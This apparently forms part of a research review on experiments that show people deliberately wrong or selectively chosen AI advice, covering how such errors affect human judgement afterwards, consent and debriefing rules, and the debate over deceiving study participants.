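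Inserting threats also changes the performance it measures. If Becker and colleagues' results apply at airports, screeners find more real weapons because the fictional ones make weapons seem common, but the improvement is mostly limited to objects that resemble the inserted ones. A hospital could insert known AI mistakes into radiologists' ordinary lists and reveal each one immediately. This would measure how well staff catch errors during real work, but a radiologist used to finding inserted false alarms might be no better at noticing a cancer the AI had missed.

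### Genuine mistakes, chosen for the purpose

The main alternative to inventing errors is to show people answers that a real model got wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* did this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could decline to answer. The researchers expected online text to mostly lack such details, so a language model would invent them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. After the first experiment, they showed participants recorded answers from the model, so they could control what people saw, as with planted errors, while keeping a real model's wording.

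In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3% of the time. In the later experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Wrong advice therefore reduced their correct answers by two-thirds. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among participants with no money at stake.

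When researchers choose questions that the AI gets wrong, the errors are real but their frequency is artificial. The AI gave almost no right answers, so participants could hardly have done better with it than without it. The experiments measure the harm from wrong answers (H), about 18 points, but not the benefit from right ones (B). If a model were right 90% of the time and H stayed the same, a gain of just over 2 points on the questions it got right would outweigh the harm.

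The choice of questions also affects what the drop in "I don't know" answers means. The paper argues that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But whether accepting an answer is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right should say "I don't know" less often when it offers an answer. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall by as much when the advice is usually correct.

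Genuine errors also depend on the model. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Users of a better model may therefore seldom see an error that a weaker model makes naturally.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by starting with a random sample of the questions people actually ask. They could record the model's answers, show participants a larger share of wrong answers than the sample contains, along with plenty of right ones, and include people who answer the same questions without AI. They could then weight the results by how often the model was right in the original sample. This would estimate the model's effect at its real error rate, provided that people respond to each answer as they would if errors were as rare as in practice. A group that saw errors at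 the real rate would test that assumption, but for a good model the group would have to be very large.

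## Harm to participants, consent and debriefing

False advice can do more damage the closer an experiment comes to real work. If researchers made the software in a working breast clinic miss 100 cancers, radiologists would miss about 32 more of them than they would without the software, assuming they responded as in the recent eye-tracking study. The women would not have agreed to that risk. Most medical researchers therefore plant errors only in vignettes, old scans and simulators. Studies in other fields also keep false advice away from real decisions. The fingerprint examiners believed their altered lists were real casework, but they were not. Dell'Acqua's recruiters screened people from a survey, so no job seeker lost an interview.

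With patients and customers protected, the remaining risks fall mainly on the participants. A clinician, for example, may learn something false from a biased model that gives every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score. Experience does not reliably correct such beliefs. In *Doctors vs. algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians generally trusted an AI's division of patients into two types, even though both types responded equally to the treatment. In one of the two experiments, the treatment did not work for anyone, and the physicians did not notice.

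Professionals may also be embarrassed to learn of their mistakes. A doctor who approved a message mistaking a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug could suffer real damage if an employer found out. Participants can also lose money. Shaw and Nave paid part of their sample for right answers while showing them a chatbot's arguments for wrong ones. The sums were trivial, but researchers who offer larger bonuses could pay everyone as if the advice had been right. People who discover that an AI misled them may also stop using tools that would help them.

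### Errors that outlast the advice

The best evidence that people learn false lessons comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants judged whether images of 2,500 "cells" contained more dark or light ones, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease called Lindsay Syndrome. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 images correctly but was always wrong on those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers then switched the AI off and asked participants to continue alone.

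Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the experiment with 86 medical students. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated it again and tested whether warnings helped. The table shows error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong. None of the AI users in the table had been warned about its errors, but the group without AI in the last row had read a general warning.

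| Experiment | AI on | No AI, same phase | After AI removed | Never had AI | Share of harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, Experiment 2 | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% | 45% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, Experiment 3 | 37% | 7% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% | 74% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, Experiment 3 | 35% | 4% | 24% | 6% | 58% |

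The last column shows the extra errors people made after losing the AI, divided by the extra errors they made while using it. In the second row, the 7% listed for people who never had AI comes from the other group's opening phase, because that group received the AI later.

The effect is large and has appeared each time, but all of these experiments used the same task and Matute worked on every one. Other work makes it less likely that the effect is limited to coloured dots. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves, in several kinds of task and with a widely used image generator.

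It is much less clear how long the errors last, because nobody tested participants again the next day. The 2023 paper describes an influence "in the long term", but participants began the unaided phase as soon as they finished the assisted one. In the 2026 online experiments, the whole task took about 14 minutes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had been following the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Images with equal numbers of dark and light cells support the second explanation. These images have no right answer, but in Experiment 3 people who had used the AI classified 3.72 of every five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 among people who had not yet used it. The AI's users seem to have changed where they drew the line between a positive and a negative sample, so telling them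 to pay more attention would not undo the change.

Noticing the AI's mistakes did not prevent this either. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had detected some.

The medical students showed little sign of the opposite harm, lasting distrust. They rated AI advice in healthcare about as trustworthy as students who had worked alone did. In the third experiment of 2026, people who had used the biased AI trusted health AI slightly more than people who had not (6.2 to 6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.8). But the researchers asked these questions before participants could have learned that the errors were deliberate, and distrust may begin when they learn this.

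The researchers invented the disease in these experiments, partly for ethical reasons, so no participant left with a false belief about a real one. The radiologists in the mammogram trial judged real images on the scale they use at work, so a similar shift in their judgment would matter more.

### Whether debriefing removes the errors

None of these experiments tested debriefing as a remedy. After the unaided phase and a questionnaire, participants gave no further answers that could show whether an explanation had helped. A simple test would be to switch off the AI, explain its bias to half of the participants, and then give everyone more images.

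Older research gives some reason to doubt that a brief explanation is enough. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores on a task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that they had assigned the scores at random in advance. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how first impressions outlast the evidence for them, generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves.

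More recent findings are encouraging but indirect. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI used personalised conversations to correct people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, they still did better than people who had a neutral conversation with an AI. The paper also describes a diagnostic study in which later unaided accuracy depended on how the AI support was organised, particularly on whether people received feedback after each case. Corrections can evidently last, but the psychology study corrected misconceptions people already had, rather than ones the experimenters had introduced.

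### The rules

The main US rules are in the Common Rule, the federal policy on human research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It allows a study to mislead its participants under either of two provisions.

An ethics board can allow researchers to leave out or change parts of the usual consent information. The main conditions are that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that researchers could not practicably do it without the change, and that the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means risk no greater than people face in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Where appropriate, researchers must afterwards give participants the information they left out.

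The other route is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. A study may deceive participants about its nature or purposes only if they agree beforehand to be unaware of or misled about them. The exemption does not itself require a debriefing.

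The American Psychological Association's ethics code is stricter in some respects. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and must then let participants withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. The code doesn't bind the many physicians and computer scientists who run planted-error experiments.

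### Applying the rules to one trial

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan that gave physicians flawed ChatGPT recommendations for three of six vignettes. A university ethics board there approved the trial two months before it began. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry includes neither the consent wording nor a debriefing plan. The discussion below describes how the American rules and the psychologists' code would apply to such a trial, though the researchers may have done some or all of what it describes.

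The exemption for benign interventions would be a doubtful choice. A 75-minute exercise is brief and painless, but physicians who have just finished a 20-hour course on evaluating AI answers might well be embarrassed to learn that they accepted a wrong one. Altered consent with full ethics board review fits better.

The consent form could leave out that researchers had inserted errors, which vignettes contained them, and that the researchers expected physicians to rely too much on ChatGPT. It would still have to explain that this was research, that taking part was voluntary, what the task involved, how long it took and who would see the scores. It could add that recommendations might be wrong and that the researchers would explain some features of the study later. It should not describe the recommendations as ChatGPT's unaltered output, because the experiment can be run without that lie.

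Public trial registration can make it hard to keep the errors secret. One trial's registration, published seven weeks before the trial began, stated that some recommendations would contain "deliberately flawed diagnostic information". Participating physicians could have looked this up. Few probably did, but researchers can ask participants at the end what they suspected.

A good debriefing would identify the three altered recommendations and explain the correct diagnoses. It would also make clear that the researchers added these errors, so that physicians don't conclude that ChatGPT is wrong half the time. Telling them how often their colleagues made the same mistakes could reduce embarrassment. Physicians in the other group need the correct answers too, because the unmodified recommendations may have contained ChatGPT's own mistakes.

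Debriefing was difficult to time because the trial ran for eight weeks, and a physician who learned about the errors on the first day could have warned colleagues who had yet to take part. The psychologists' code would allow the researchers to wait until the last participant had finished, but in the meantime a physician might treat a patient based on false information from a vignette. The researchers could give each physician the correct diagnoses as soon as that physician finished, and explain where the errors came from once the trial ended.

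The Common Rule lets participants stop at any time without penalty, but it gives them no general right to have existing data deleted. The psychologists' code lets participants who were deceived withdraw their data, so researchers have to keep a link between each person and their answers until a stated deadline after the debriefing.

Withdrawals could distort the result, because the people who were misled most have the most reason to withdraw their data. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on average. If two of them had scored 45% and withdrawn their data, the average would have risen to about 76.1%, and the raw gap between the groups would have shrunk from 11.6 points to 8.8. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

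### The dispute over deception

Many economics laboratories and journals ban deception altogether, mainly for practical reasons. Economists need participants to believe what they are told about payments, rules and other players, and people who have been deceived once may start to doubt all of it. One researcher's deception can therefore undermine later studies by anyone who recruits the same people.

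The objection that deception makes participants suspicious in later studies is especially strong for planted errors. Someone who learns in a debriefing that a radiology tool was rigged will probably look for false suggestions in the next study, which would then overestimate how well radiologists catch errors. There are few specialists, so the same people are likely to take part again. Vicente and Matute excluded online participants who had been in their team's earlier experiments, but a team cannot easily exclude people who have been in another team's.

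Psychologists reply that some behaviour disappears when people know what a study is about. Researchers can't observe whether participants trust a false suggestion unprompted if they have already told them which suggestion is false. Psychologists also argue that the damage to later studies is small, and that a proper debriefing deals with most of the harm to participants.

Experiments on whether deceiving participants affects later studies have had mixed results. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter reported in 2008 that deceiving people affected which of them came back for another study and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved in it. Barrera and Simpson, in two experiments published in 2012, found that neither being deceived nor learning about deception affected the validity of later results. Neither team studied AI advice. The effect on who returns could matter a good deal in experiments with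 bad AI advice, because if people who felt foolish stay away, later samples will contain too many people who are hard to fool.

Economists and psychologists are closer on deception than their argument suggests, since economists object much more to false statements than to missing information. A study that plants errors can withhold which advice is wrong without describing the tool falsely. Lyell and colleagues went further and described alerts as highly accurate when they were wrong half the time. Both an economist and a psychologist could ask whether the study would have worked as well if it had said "the alerts may be wrong".

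### What happens when participants know more

The 2026 experiments by Vicente and Matute show what researchers might lose by being honest with participants. The general warning was that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table again gives error rates on the type of image the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read about errors | AI on | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
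| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |

The general warning roughly halved errors in Experiment 2 but made almost no difference in Experiment 3 while the AI was on. The paper concludes that the warning in Experiment 3 reduced the errors people carried over, because unwarned people differed significantly from people who never had AI and warned people did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant either. The evidence that warnings help is moderate at best. The evidence on whether "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is also weak, since the two groups did not differ significantly in any phase.

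Telling people how accurate the AI was did not improve their estimates of its accuracy. The AI was wrong on 16.7% of images, a figure the researchers had rounded to 20% in the instructions. People who had read nothing about accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%.

Warnings can also make people reject good advice. These experiments did not find this effect, but people could classify the other images almost perfectly without help, so rejecting the AI's correct labels would have done them little harm. On a difficult task, the same warning might reduce the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

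Warning participants that the advice may be wrong changes what an experiment measures, from how often people question advice unprompted to how well they find errors they have reason to expect. For chatbots, the warned condition may be closer to ordinary use, because they commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. A warned group would therefore be worth including even if nobody objected to deception.

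Researchers should be careful about announcing an exact number of errors, because a physician who knows that three of six recommendations are wrong can stop looking after finding three, which no doctor can do at work. Stating a percentage, as Dell'Acqua did with his recruiters, reveals less if the errors fall at random. It still lets people adjust their effort to the tool's accuracy, so it suits studies of that adjustment better than studies of whether people would trust the tool without being told its accuracy.

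Researchers who use errors the AI tool actually made don't have to lie about where the advice came from, but by selecting those errors they can still mislead participants about how often the tool is wrong. Asking participants to agree in advance that the study may mislead them is more open and doesn't reveal what the deception is, but it may make them suspicious of true instructions.

### Errors as teaching material

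Seeing an AI make mistakes in a safe setting could also benefit participants. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) piloted an exercise for second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining 94 did, so students seem to have known that it changed their minds but not whether it made them more accurate.

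The paper's abstract describes no planted errors, so the 26 students were probably misled by the chatbot's natural errors or by their own reading of its answers. Some may have changed their minds on a second look, which the study can't rule out because no group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such exercises, but the pilot consisted only of the lecture and the case, so the results don't show whether discussion helps students recognise the next error.

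Planting an error would guarantee that every student saw one, and the teacher could prepare an explanation of it. Students would also need to see sound advice, or they might learn only to distrust the chatbot. Some weeks later, the school could test whether they had learned to tell right advice from wrong by giving them new cases with both kinds and comparing their results with those of students who had attended only the lecture.
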